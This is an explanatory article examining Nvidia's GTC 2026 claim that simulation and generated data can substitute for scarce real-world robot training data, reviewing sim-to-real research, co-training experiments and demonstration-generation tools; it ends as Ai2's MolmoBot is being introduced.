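# Nvidia's GTC 2026 argument that computing power can replace scarce robot data

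## What Nvidia claimed in March 2026, and the data shortage behind it

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, argued at its GTC developer conference in March 2026 that robots will never get enough training data from the real world, and that computers can generate the rest. Data is the main thing robotics lacks. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but no comparable store of recordings exists for robots. If computing power can make up for the shortage, robots may improve about as fast as companies buy chips. Otherwise, their progress will depend on how fast people can record robots at work, which is much slower.

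The claim came near the end of the keynote on 16 March, in a video that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, narrated. In the transcript of Nvidia's keynote (2026), Huang describes the real world as diverse, unpredictable and full of edge cases, meaning situations so rare that a robot may meet them once or never. Then comes the claim: "Real world data will never be enough to train for every scenario." Robots need data from AI and simulation, Huang continued, and for them "compute is data". With enough of it, developers everywhere were "closing the physical AI data gap". ("Physical AI" is Nvidia's term for AI that runs robots, cars and other machines.)

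The first half of this claim is hard to dispute, since no dataset, real or simulated, covers every scenario. Nvidia's argument depends on the second half, that computers can produce data good enough to substitute for recordings nobody has.

Rev Lebaredian, the vice president in charge of Nvidia's simulation software, summarized the argument in a press release: "In this new era, compute is data." A week after the conference, Nvidia used the slogan as a blog heading and added that real-world data is "no longer the moat", meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The wording had been narrower in January, when Huang said at the CES trade show that "Cosmos turns compute into data", as van der Hoeven reported in *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. Cosmos is Nvidia's family of video-generating models.

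Nvidia was describing the data shortage before GTC 2026. At the robotics day it held during its Washington conference on 28 October 2025, one of its researchers spoke of "the big data gap in robotics", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to turn the data problem in robotics into a compute problem*. The researchers there drew the available data as a pyramid, with web data as the wide base, synthetic data from simulators in the middle, and a small, expensive tip of recordings from real robots. The pyramid dates back at least to a November 2024 talk, *data pyramid and data flywheel for robotic foundation models* (2024). Nvidia's researchers defined it more fully in *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on the company's first open model for humanoid robots, where the base also includes videos of people. Each higher layer has less data, but the data is a closer fit to a particular robot. The lower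 layers teach a model in a general way what the world looks like and how things move, and the recordings at the tip teach it to apply that knowledge to a real machine.

In Washington the researchers added a prediction: robots will learn to handle every task once synthetic data outgrows the data on the web. (The figure would then no longer be a pyramid.)

### What robot training data is

A robot that learns uses a policy, a model trained to turn camera images, joint readings and instructions into movements. Training a policy usually requires demonstrations, which are recordings of what the robot sensed and did at each moment of a task. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) gives the example of two robot arms pouring water from a pitcher into a glass. A few seconds of pouring provide many training examples, each pairing the camera images and joint positions at one instant with the movement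 that came next. The model predicts that movement, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters to make the next prediction slightly better.

Most of these recordings have traditionally come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer logs data from the cameras and joints. The data suits the robot very well because the robot itself produced it, but every hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which hurts recordings of delicate work, and that only a fraction of the footage is useful for training. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* paper states, "Robot data scales linearly with human labor", meaning that twice the data takes twice the work. Nvidia wants to increase the amount of data without a proportional increase in human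 work.

A paragraph from the web already works as a training example for a language model, which can learn to predict the second half from the first. Web video is less useful for training robots because a clip of somebody pouring water doesn't include the joint angles and grip forces that a policy has to output. Recordings from robots do include the actions, but they transfer poorly from one machine to another because arms, hands, sensors and control schemes differ. *GR00T N1* calls the result "data islands".

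Robot data also doesn't accumulate as a by-product of something else, as web text did. A robot deployed to clean houses would record house-cleaning all day. But Deepak Pathak, the head of the robotics company Skild AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI for its article *robot startups are trying everything* that nobody deploys a robot until it can do something useful, and getting it there takes data.

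Language model developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while roboticists count hours of data, so measuring the shortage requires a conversion. The third column below assumes that each second of recording gives 30 examples, about one per video frame. The figures for GR00T 2, a robot model that Nvidia presented in November 2026, come from *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

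| Data | Size | Rough number of examples | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated stock of good, accessible text | 300 trillion tokens | 300 trillion | Potter, from Epoch AI |
| Training text of the largest AI models | tens of trillions of tokens | tens of trillions | Potter |
| Training text of GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 300 billion | Potter |
| GR00T 2: video from cameras that people wore | 403,000 hours | 44 billion, without robot actions | 易 |
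| GR00T 2: teleoperation | 23,500 hours | 2.5 billion | 易 |
| ABC-130K, the largest open robot dataset | 3,500 hours | 0.4 billion | Understanding AI |

By this count, the largest open robot dataset is about 1/100,000 the size of the text used to train a leading language model, and Nvidia's teleoperation data is about 1/10,000 the size. The conversion is crude because neighboring video frames are nearly identical, which makes the robot numbers look too big, but each frame also carries far more information than a word. Even if the conversion were off by a factor of ten in either direction, the gap would still be at least a thousandfold.

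The table doesn't show how much data a robot needs. Potter treats that as an open question, and a policy for folding laundry may need far less data than the whole internet contains.

Nvidia's own figures are 88 hours of in-house teleoperation for *GR00T N1* in March 2025 and 23,500 hours for GR00T 2 more than a year later. These are hard to reconcile with The Decoder's October article, which gave models like GR00T "a few million hours" of teleoperation data, a number that would make the gap look much smaller.

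### Two ways to learn and two ways to simulate

Learning from demonstrations is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behavioral cloning, in which the policy copies what the person did. If *o*ₜ is what the robot senses at moment *t*, *a*ₜ is the action in the recording, and π is the policy, training adjusts the parameters of π to minimize the squared error ‖π(*o*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖², averaged over all recorded moments. Recent policies use more elaborate versions and predict several actions at a time (16 for GR00T N1), but they share its weakness. The policy learns what to do in situations like the recorded ones but has little guidance in others, and a small slip of the gripper can be enough to put the robot in an unfamiliar situation. This is why edge cases matter so much to Nvidia's argument.

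Reinforcement learning can train a robot without demonstrations. The robot tries something, a program scores the attempt with a reward, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Since this can take millions of attempts, developers usually run it in simulation. The robotics company Figure, for example, had a virtual copy of its humanoid practice walking, then loaded the resulting policy onto the physical robot, which walked. The method struggles when success is rare, because a robot earns no reward until it succeeds. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer in a nail. Rewarding only the finished job failed, but with extra rewards for intermediate steps the robot learned in 50 hours of training, though its technique was awkward. When the researchers supplied 25 human demonstrations, the robot hammered better and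 needed only about six hours of training, so a very small amount of human data replaced most of the computing.

A physics simulator is software that computes motion and contact from hand-written equations. Engineers enter the shapes, weights and friction of the robot and its surroundings, and the simulator calculates what happens when the robot moves. Nvidia's Isaac Sim and Google DeepMind's MuJoCo are two widely used examples. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a scene at once, so robots learn "in days what would take years in the real world", according to Nvidia's *From Simulation to Production*. It also provides the exact position of every object, which a camera in a kitchen does not. But if the equations are inaccurate or engineers enter the wrong numbers, for example for friction, the robot practices under the wrong physical conditions.

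A world model does a similar job without the equations. It is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes change, and it can continue a starting image according to an instruction or an action. Nvidia's Cosmos models are world models. A world model can produce scenes that are hard to build in a physics simulator; *GR00T N1* shows a robot tipping the contents of a mesh cup into a bin. But a generated video can look right even if the objects in it don't obey physics. Like other video, it also lacks joint angles, so a second model has to infer the actions. And the network itself learned only from recordings of the real world. In Huang's narration at GTC, developers first train world models on internet-scale video and human demonstrations, then generate data.

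### The three computers

Nvidia sells hardware for each stage of this process and calls the set its three computers, which it lists in an article it has since updated (Nvidia, 2024). DGX supercomputers train the models. RTX PRO servers run Cosmos and Omniverse, the company's platform for 3D simulation, to generate data and test policies. Jetson Thor, a small computer inside the robot, runs the finished policy, which must select movements within milliseconds.

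"Compute is data" is a claim about the middle computer, the one that runs simulations. A company that trains only on teleoperation data needs a computer for training and another in the robot, and could use simulation just for testing. If Nvidia is right, the same company also needs servers that produce training data around the clock. Nvidia therefore has a commercial stake in the claim, which doesn't make it wrong but is a good reason to judge it by how real robots perform.

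On the day of the keynote, Nvidia (2026) announced the world model Cosmos 3, version 1.0 of the physics engine Newton, and early access to the robot model GR00T N1.7 and the training software Isaac Lab 3.0. It also previewed another robot model, GR00T N2, and introduced the Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, a reference design for turning recordings into larger datasets. Nvidia released Cosmos 3 on 1 June (Nvidia, 2026). On 9 November it introduced GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). 易 reported that Nvidia released 100,000 hours of human video and planned to publish GR00T 2's weights and code in December.

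### Three readings of "compute is data"

The slogan leaves open how much real data is needed before computers can generate more. It could mean that synthetic data replaces recordings from real robots. A company would then build simulated scenes, train a policy in them and put that policy on a physical robot. Zero-shot transfer, in which the policy works on the real robot with no further training, would be evidence for this. If replacement works for most tasks, companies can get robot data by buying computing time.

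Nvidia's claim could also mean that compute multiplies a small amount of real data. People record some demonstrations, and software turns them into ten or a thousand times as many. Somebody still has to operate a robot, but for days instead of years. A policy that keeps improving as the generated data grows, while the amount of real data stays the same, would be evidence that this works.

Synthetic data might instead only supplement a large real dataset by covering cases that are rare or dangerous to record. In that case, whoever has the most recordings would keep their advantage, and more compute would help only slightly.

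Nvidia's more detailed statements mostly describe multiplying real data. In the keynote video, the company Peritas AI trains an operating-room robot by "multiplying their data" with Cosmos. Nvidia's blog says the Data Factory Blueprint produces datasets "from limited real-world inputs". Another Nvidia post from the week of the conference, *From Simulation to Production*, has a section on turning compute into data. The process it describes starts with sensor logs and teleoperation, blends them with simulation and then amplifies the result. Lebaredian also assumed in 2025 that there would be some real data to start from. The Robot Report quotes a suggestion from a press briefing to "let robots dream data" instead of capturing it by hand, and the first step is to train a Cosmos model on teleoperation recordings of a single task.

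In *GR00T N1*, Nvidia's researchers report training video models on their 88 hours of teleoperation and generating 827 hours of new robot video. Separately, they expanded a limited set of human demonstrations into 780,000 simulated ones, equivalent to 6,500 hours of recording, in 11 hours of computing. They write that the simulated data "supplement" the real data, which sounds like the most modest of the three readings, though both methods multiplied the amount of data.

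Nvidia cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that synthetic data will grow from 20% of the training data for edge scenarios to more than 90% by 2030. Even at that share, real data may still be necessary. The 827 generated hours and 88 real hours add up to a total that was already nine-tenths synthetic, but without the 88 real hours there would have been nothing to train the video models on.

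The blog heading about the moat goes further than these descriptions. It is compatible with the idea that computing power multiplies real data, since a competitor could catch up from a small amount of its own, but it contradicts the idea that synthetic data is only a supplement. For walking, simulation already routinely replaces real data. Understanding AI reports that practically every humanoid maker teaches its robots to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, and the robot version of Disney's snowman Olaf, which joined Huang on stage at GTC, learned to walk that way too. Whether synthetic data can replace real data may therefore depend on the skill, and work with the hands may need more real data than walking does.

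The best-known summary of Nvidia's position comes from The Decoder rather than Nvidia, in the headline *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem*. The article describes synthetic data replacing "expensive real-world data collection", so that computing power rather than fleet size limits progress. Nvidia's slogans suggest the same thing, but its descriptions of the process are more modest. Nearly all of them begin with somebody recording something, so a company would still need some recordings to multiply.

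## Why skills learned in simulation can fail on real robots

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of simulated trials but only 50% of trials on the real robot. The 40-point difference is the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define it as

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where π is the policy and J is its average score in simulation or in the real world. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, J is the success rate. The survey treats this loss separately from the differences between the two worlds themselves, because many of those differences never affect a task. Half of its twelve authors work at Nvidia, and they write that "there are no perfect simulators". What matters for Nvidia's claim is how much success the errors cost, and whether more computing power removes them.

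A policy can perform almost as well on a real robot as in simulation and still fail most of the time. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated demonstrations to train a humanoid robot to put a banana in a basket. The robot succeeded in 39 of 100 simulated trials and 7 of 20 real ones. These success rates differ by only four percentage points, so the real robot's success rate is a more useful measure than the gap.

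### Five kinds of mismatch

The most obvious mismatch between simulation and reality is appearance. Yang and colleagues trained one policy on 100 demonstrations rendered with ordinary 3D graphics and another on 100 rendered with Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft colored blobs. On the real robot, both policies walked to the table almost every time, but the one trained on ordinary graphics picked up the banana in 3 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 for the other. Grasping an object requires a more precise estimate of its position than walking up to it does.

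Contact is harder to simulate accurately because simulators approximate what happens when two surfaces touch. MuJoCo, for example, lets solid objects sink slightly into each other to keep the calculation smooth. This is usually harmless, but according to *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a simulated part can slide into a tight fit where the real part would jam. A robot trained only in that simulator would have no practice with jams. Friction causes similar problems because real surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues list grasps that slip unexpectedly as a typical result of simplified contact. Reinforcement learning can make these problems worse because it rewards any behavior that succeeds in the simulator, including behavior that depends on objects overlapping.

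Most robot simulators also treat objects, and the robot's own limbs, as perfectly rigid. A policy that has practiced with a cable that never twists may miss the socket when a real cable twists in the gripper and turns the plug. Better models of soft objects exist, including one method that guarantees simulated soft bodies never pass through each other, but someone still has to measure how stiff a particular object, such as a sponge, is.

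Sensors add noise and delay. A camera image is already slightly old when the policy receives it, and the motors take more time to respond. If the total delay is 100 milliseconds and the arm moves at half a meter per second, the gripper is five centimeters from where the image shows it, which is enough to miss the handle of a cup. Depth cameras, which measure distance, also lose readings on shiny and transparent surfaces, so a drinking glass with a perfect outline in simulation may leave a hole in the real depth image.

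People are the least predictable part of a scene, and simulators usually leave them out or replace them with figures that follow simple scripts. In *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a person suddenly moved an object while a robot was reaching for it. A policy trained on ordinary simulated movements and 35 real demonstrations succeeded at the first attempt in 25% of trials. The researchers then added simulated episodes, still without people, in which the object jumped 2 to 20 centimeters just as the gripper arrived, and success rose to 60%.

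Small errors can compound during a task because each mistake makes further ones more likely. *Physical AI* cites a 2010 result by the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell for policies that copy demonstrations. If such a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations like the recorded ones, the resulting loss in performance over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *T*²ε. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple that loss. Mismatches between simulation and reality affect handling objects more than walking, since handling depends more on contact, soft materials and vision. *Physical AI* reports that transferring handling skills to real robots typically involves some real data.

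### Three remedies

Domain randomization trains a policy on many slightly different simulators. An engineer chooses settings to vary, such as friction, mass, lighting and camera position, and gives each a range. Before every practice episode, the software draws a value from each range. The policy doesn't receive these values as input, so it has to learn movements that work across most of them. If ξ is the full set of settings and p(ξ) is their distribution, the goal of training is to find the policy π that maximizes its performance J_ξ(π), averaged over p(ξ). The engineer doesn't need to know the table's exact friction, as long as it lies inside the range.

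Randomizing the simulation is the remedy that best fits Nvidia's argument, because it mainly requires computing time. But it covers only variations that engineers think of and the simulator can produce. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, used a simulator that randomized textures, lighting and clutter. They then tested real robots on wrinkled tablecloths, among plush toys and under a flashing lamp. The simulator's textures had no such wrinkles, and its lighting changed only between episodes. Policies trained on this simulated data and then on 80 real recordings per task succeeded in 47.5% of trials in familiar scenes and 27.5% in the new ones.

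System identification instead fits one simulator to the real machine. Engineers send the robot a series of commands and record what happens, then run the same commands in the simulator and adjust its settings until the results match. For example, a box that starts sliding at one meter per second stops after about 17 centimeters if the friction coefficient is 0.3, 13 if it is 0.4 and 10 if it is 0.5. If the real box stops after 13 centimeters, the engineers set the coefficient to 0.4.

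With many settings and noisy measurements, a range of answers may fit. *Physical AI* writes the problem as

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) p(ξ)

where D is the set of real recordings. The probability of a group of settings is proportional to how well they reproduce the recordings, times how plausible they were beforehand, for example from a motor's data sheet. The uncertainty that remains can supply the ranges for domain randomization, so the two methods work well together.

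However, the recordings have to contain the right events. Grasps that never slip provide little information about sliding friction. A strong motor with a heavy load can also move much like a weaker motor with a lighter one, so a recording may not distinguish the two. System identification only adjusts the settings in the simulator's equations, so it can't add a mechanism they leave out, such as the twisting of a cable.

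Co-training leaves the simulator's remaining errors in place and trains one policy on simulated and real demonstrations together. It minimizes

L = αL_sim + (1 − α)L_real

L_sim is the policy's average error in copying the simulated demonstrations, and L_real is its average error in copying the real ones. α is the probability that a training example comes from simulation rather than from real data.

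The choice matters because teams usually have far more simulated data than real data. Suppose a team has 50 real demonstrations and 3,000 simulated ones, all the same length, and trains on batches of 256 examples.

| α | Real examples per batch | Weight of one real demonstration, relative to a simulated one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.984 (all data pooled) | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 26 |
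| 0.5 | 128 | 60 |

If the policy's error is 0.02 on simulated examples and 0.20 on real ones, pooling the data gives a total loss of 0.023. Only about a seventh of that comes from the real examples, so training gives them little weight. At α = 0.9, the loss is 0.038 and the real examples account for just over half. But a lower α means repeating the same 50 real demonstrations more often, and the policy may memorize them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used about these numbers of demonstrations. In experiments that replaced the real world with a second simulator to allow hundreds of trials, the best results came with α between 0.7 and 0.984.

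### Does real data still help?

Yang and colleagues tested whether real demonstrations improve a policy that already has plenty of simulated ones. They gave a G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree three tasks: putting a banana in a basket, squatting to pick up a hat and placing it on a cabinet, and carrying a fruit basket past a cabinet door that it first had to close with its foot. For each task, people steered a simulated robot through 15 demonstrations, and software adapted these to new positions until it had 800 successful ones. All the policies started from Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and the researchers tested each one in 20 real trials per task.

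Trained on 100 real demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 46.7% of trials. With 100 simulated demonstrations instead, the rate was 43.3%, and with 800 it was 66.7%. Adding 400 simulated demonstrations to the 100 real ones left success at 46.7%. Adding 800 raised it to 53.3%, still below the 66.7% reached with 800 simulated demonstrations alone.

That result is surprising but not very firm. The two policies with 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 40 and 32 of 60 trials, and a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in seven if they were equally good.

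A smaller experiment by the same team suggests a cause. They recorded 25 real demonstrations with the banana on the lower part of the table and generated 25 simulated ones with it on the upper part. A policy trained only on the simulated data succeeded in 4 of 5 trials on the upper part. Adding the real data reduced that to 2 of 5. The team then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot, filmed them, and replaced the simulated images with the real ones. The actions in the training data stayed the same, but the new policy succeeded in all 5 trials on both parts of the table. Five trials are very few, but the problem seems to have been the simulated images rather than the movements.

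*HyperSim*, by contrast, found that adding real data to simulated data raised success rates. Dong and colleagues, most of them at Huawei's cloud division, had a robot move an object such as a red plug from a deep bin to one of two neighboring bins. They tested two policies: π0, a large model from the company Physical Intelligence that had already been trained on data from many robots, and ACT, a smaller policy without that prior training. With simulated data alone, π0 succeeded in 75% of 20 trials and ACT in 25%, with up to three attempts allowed per trial. Adding 35 real demonstrations raised these figures to 95% and 80%. The real demonstrations alone gave 70% and 60%, so both policies did best with the mixture.

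Lei and colleagues propose an explanation for when co-training, which mixes simulated and real data, works. A policy first condenses each camera image into a list of numbers, then computes an action from that list. If simulated and real images produce completely different lists, the policy in effect learns two separate skills, and its training in simulation doesn't affect how it acts on real images. If the lists are identical, the policy can't distinguish simulation from reality and may output an action learned in simulation when the real robot needs a different one. Co-training works best between these extremes, when similar situations produce similar lists that still carry some information about whether the image was simulated or real.

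The team found evidence for both parts of this. In most of their tests, success rose as the simulated and real representations became more alike, but a small classifier could still tell them apart almost perfectly. They also ran tests between two simulators that looked alike but gave objects different masses, friction and sizes. On two of three tasks, success was lower than when the simulators also looked different. The policy apparently had too few clues to tell which physics applied, so more realistic images alone wouldn't have helped.

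With 50 demonstrations per task, a real robot succeeded in 25 of 90 trials. Ordinary co-training raised this to 46. The total rose to 63 when the researchers labeled each example as simulated or real and trained the rest of the representation to look the same for both. The last two totals use the best of three values of α for each task, so they are somewhat inflated.

Fang and colleagues instead trained in two stages, first on 500 simulated demonstrations per task and 500 recordings of people doing the same task, then on 80 real robot recordings alone. In the unfamiliar scenes, the policy succeeded in 62.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when trained only on the real robot data. For one task, stacking bowls, they also tried training on all the data in a single stage with the same amount of computing. That policy succeeded in 11 of 20 trials (55%), compared with 15 of 20 (75%) for staged training.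 They attribute the difference to interference between the data sources, which staged training avoids by ending on real robot data.

| Experiment | Real demonstrations per task | Real only | Simulation only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, GR00T N1.7 | 100 | 46.7% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Dong and colleagues, π0 | 35 | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| Dong and colleagues, ACT | 35 | 60% | 25% | 80% |
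| Lei and colleagues, ordinary co-training | 50 | 28% | not tested | 51% |
| Fang and colleagues, unfamiliar scenes, no human recordings | 80 | 8.8% | not tested | 27.5% |

In every row, adding simulated data to real data raised success rates. The results conflict only on the effect of adding real data to simulated data, which just two of the teams tested on real robots.

The difference comes partly from how much the simulated data lacked. ACT succeeded in only a quarter of its trials after training in simulation, and Dong and colleagues think the real demonstrations taught it mainly about contact. Yang and colleagues had already built their simulation from phone images of the test room, and their real demonstrations covered the same positions as the simulated ones, so the real data added little except the scene's true appearance.

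The explanation by Lei and colleagues would also account for the drop. If the humanoid's policy learned to handle simulated and real images as two separate skills, then when given real images it would rely mostly on its 100 real demonstrations, which alone produced a 46.7% success rate. A policy trained without real data would have to use what it learned in simulation. The explanation fits the banana experiment, where success recovered once all the images were real, but nobody has tested it on the full tasks.

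### Which errors more computing can reduce

More computing helps most when a policy fails because it hasn't practiced in enough situations. Yang and colleagues moved the robot's starting point, the objects and their destinations, and in one test changed which object went where. The policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 23% of these trials. Policies trained on 800 simulated demonstrations per task that covered such changes succeeded in 69%, without any new real recordings. More computing power can also allow smaller time steps, stricter contact calculations and more realistic images, which reduce errors in carrying out the simulator's equations.

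More computing power can't supply facts about the world that the simulator lacks. If the simulated friction is wrong, generating a million episodes repeats the error in every demonstration. Randomizing friction helps if the range includes the true value, but engineers have to know roughly what that value is. The same goes for the stiffness of a sponge or the delay in a camera. If the simulator leaves out a mechanism, such as the twist of a cable, it also needs better equations or a model that learns from recordings. To simulate people, engineers need observations of what people do around robots.

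These measurements may be cheap compared with collecting thousands of demonstrations. Yang and colleagues built their simulated room and seven objects from phone images in a little over seven hours of processing, for $22.82. Fang and colleagues found that 8 real robot demonstrations of bowl stacking, combined with simulated and human data, worked about as well in unfamiliar scenes as 160 real demonstrations alone. This is good evidence that computing power can make limited real data more useful, though the saving in robot time also depended on 500 recordings of people. Developers also need to set aside some real data to check the simulator's accuracy, because recordings used to adjust it can't provide an independent check.

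Real data can also show where to use computing power. In *Active Generative Simulation*, Ma, Saxena and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm 10 real demonstrations of each of four tasks, and it succeeded in 26 of 80 trials. Adding simulated data with randomly chosen tasks, camera angles, table colors and object positions lowered this to 23. When the researchers increased the simulated data from 1,600 to 8,000 demonstrations on two of the tasks, success stalled or fell. The comparison is slightly unfair to randomization, since many of the simulated episodes showed a different task from the one the robot had to do. A larger pretrained policy did benefit from the random data, improving from 19 successes to 30.

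Ma and colleagues then trained a network to score simulated examples by how much they helped a small stand-in policy copy real demonstrations it hadn't been trained on. The simulator generated more examples like the high-scoring ones, and the researchers used them to train the same kind of policy as in the first comparison. This policy succeeded in 58 of 80 trials, about as many as one trained after an expert matched the simulator to the real scene by hand. But the method could adjust only the settings the researchers had listed. Background and lighting weren't among them, so generating more data didn't bring either closer to the real room.

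## Making demonstrations in a physics simulator

Many of these experiments needed far more simulated demonstrations than anyone would want to record by hand. Software can make them by varying a few human demonstrations, as it did for Yang and colleagues and for Nvidia's GR00T N1. It can also plan the robot's movements from a script, with no human demonstration. The research institute Ai2, rather than Nvidia, has produced the best evidence that simulated demonstrations can replace real ones, and it used scripts to make them.

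### Multiplying human demonstrations

People who record robot data often repeat nearly the same movements. For example, picking up a mug on the left side of a counter is much like picking it up on the right. *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) used this similarity to turn about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000. Most of the team worked at Nvidia.

For each task, a person usually teleoperates a simulated robot through about ten demonstrations. The software cuts each recording into segments that involve one object each. Making coffee, for example, includes grasping the coffee pod and inserting it into the machine. The simulator then puts the objects in new places, and the software shifts a recorded segment so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the object. If T_grip is a pose of the gripper in the recording (its position and orientation), the new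 pose is

T′_grip = T′_obj · T_obj⁻¹ · T_grip

where T_obj is the object's pose in the recording and T′_obj is its pose in the new scene. Suppose the mug was at (40, 20) on a table measured in centimeters, and the gripper was 10 cm to its left, at (30, 20). In the new scene the mug is at (60, 30) and has turned a quarter turn counterclockwise. The gripper's offset from the mug turns with it, from (−10, 0) to (0, −10), so the gripper goes to (60, 20) and approaches the same side of the mug as before.

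The software adds a straight movement from the gripper's current position to the start of the segment, copies the opening and closing of the gripper, and runs the result in the simulator. Some attempts fail, for instance because the arm drifts slightly off its path. The software discards these and keeps trying until it has enough successes, usually 1,000 for each version of a task. In one gear-assembly task only 8.2% of attempts succeeded, so 1,000 demonstrations took about 12,000 attempts. Computing power replaces human work here, since nobody has to watch the failures. But the filter can skew the data. In the gear-assembly task, more than 850 of the 1,000 demonstrations came from just three human recordings.

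In simulation, a policy trained to thread a needle through a hole in a tripod succeeded in 19% of trials after training on ten human demonstrations and 98% after training on 1,000 generated ones. Success fell to 61% when the objects could start anywhere in a larger area, and to 38% when they started in new areas. On most of the tasks the team compared, 200 demonstrations generated from ten human ones worked about as well as 200 human ones. Increasing the generated demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 raised success considerably, but increasing them to 5,000 added little more. One likely reason is that all 5,000 are variations on the same ten recordings.

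Mandlekar and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm. The arm had to carry out every attempt, so the method saved the operator's time but not the robot's. Policies trained on the resulting data stacked blocks in 36% of 50 trials and loaded a coffee machine in 14%. Policies trained on only the ten original recordings never succeeded at either task, even though the objects stayed within a smaller area. The researchers suspect that the long connecting movements they added for safety were hard for the policy to imitate.

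Humanoids need a more complicated version because they have two arms and hands with fingers. *DexMimicGen* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gave each arm its own list of segments. The arms can work independently, as when each picks up a different part. But the software makes one wait for the other when both lift a tray, or when one hand has to finish pouring before the other moves the bowl. The fingers repeat the recorded movements. The team generated 21,000 demonstrations of nine tasks from 60 human ones.

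They also tested a real humanoid on sorting cans. They replayed human demonstrations in a simulated copy of the scene, used them to generate more, and transferred the generated movements back to the real world. The resulting policy succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 0% for one trained only on the human demonstrations. The result covers only one task, in a scene that the team had deliberately copied in simulation.

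### What 780,000 demonstrations in 11 hours means

Nvidia used DexMimicGen to produce GR00T N1's 780,000 simulated demonstrations, and offers developers a similar tool called GR00T-Mimic. *GR00T N1* reports that the demonstrations total 6,500 hours and took 11 hours to generate. They therefore average 30 seconds each, and each hour of generation produced about 590 hours of demonstrations. A person recording 40 hours a week would need more than three years to produce the same amount.

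The paper doesn't explain what the 6,500 hours refers to. Its list of training data includes only 1,743 hours of simulation. If those hours contain the 540,000 demonstrations the paper describes for pretraining, each lasts just under 12 seconds on average. At that length, 780,000 would last about 2,500 hours. Nvidia may have included the time people spend resetting the scene and redoing mistakes. In Nvidia's *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* (2025), a trained operator needs about a minute to record one good demonstration. At that speed, 780,000 would take 13,000 hours.

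The 11 hours are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of processors. With twice as many, Nvidia could presumably have finished in about half the time. The figure doesn't appear to include the time spent modeling the objects, building the scenes or recording the original demonstrations.

The biggest problem with the ratio is that it counts near-copies as independent recordings. For pretraining, people recorded a few dozen demonstrations. The software then generated 10,000 for each of 54 pairs of starting places and destinations, such as plates, baskets and shelves. If "a few dozen" means 50, that is more than 10,000 generated demonstrations for each human one. The objects and their positions vary, but every demonstration shows a robot moving something from one place on a table to another, using movements from those few dozen recordings. Three years of human recording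 would probably include many more ways of doing things.

So the ratio measures how quickly Nvidia's computers produce successful variations. Measuring how much a robot learns from them requires training the same policy with and without the generated data. Nvidia reports that adding synthetic data to real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40%. But the paper contains no such test of the simulated demonstrations, and the announcement doesn't list the tasks or make clear whether 40% means a rise from, say, 50% to 70% or from 50% to 90%. A gain of roughly that size is plausible, since *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that simulated data improved the performance of a robot arm and a humanoid on real tasks by an average of 38%. Neither figure shows that the simulated data was worth as much as 6,500 hours of real recordings.

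Nvidia's published example of GR00T-Mimic is weaker evidence. After training on 1,000 generated demonstrations, a robot arm stacked cubes in 84% of 50 trials. However, the trials were simulated, and the policy received the cubes' exact positions, which a real robot would have to work out from camera images.

### Starting from videos of people

These methods still need someone to steer a robot through each new kind of task. In November 2026 Nvidia introduced Video to Data, an open workflow that, as Docca reports, turns videos of people into simulated robot demonstrations. If it works for many tasks, people could demonstrate them with their own hands, which is faster than teleoperation.

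Nvidia has applied the workflow to TACO, a research dataset of people handling objects with both hands. The software converts their movements into movements for a pair of robot hands made by Sharpa, a step called retargeting. Simulated robot hands then imitate the original demonstration. The simulation matters because a robot's fingers have different lengths and joints from a person's, so a copied hand pose may not hold the object. Claru's *Example Retargeted Motion and Simulated Robot Execution Derived from TACO* (2026), a catalog entry for one of the resulting datasets, lists 121,500 episodes.

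That is a lot of data for hands with many joints, which are especially hard to teleoperate. But the number of episodes doesn't show how well the movements work on physical hands, where errors in simulated contact and friction matter most. Nvidia is also running a public challenge to improve the workflow.

### Demonstrations from a script

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released MolmoBot on 11 March 2026, five days before Huang's keynote. MolmoBot is a set of policies trained without any recordings from real robots or any human demonstrations. *MolmoBot* (2026) contrasts this approach with Nvidia's data pyramid, in which "real data remains essential". The project ran on Nvidia chips but used the MuJoCo simulator rather than Nvidia's Isaac Sim.

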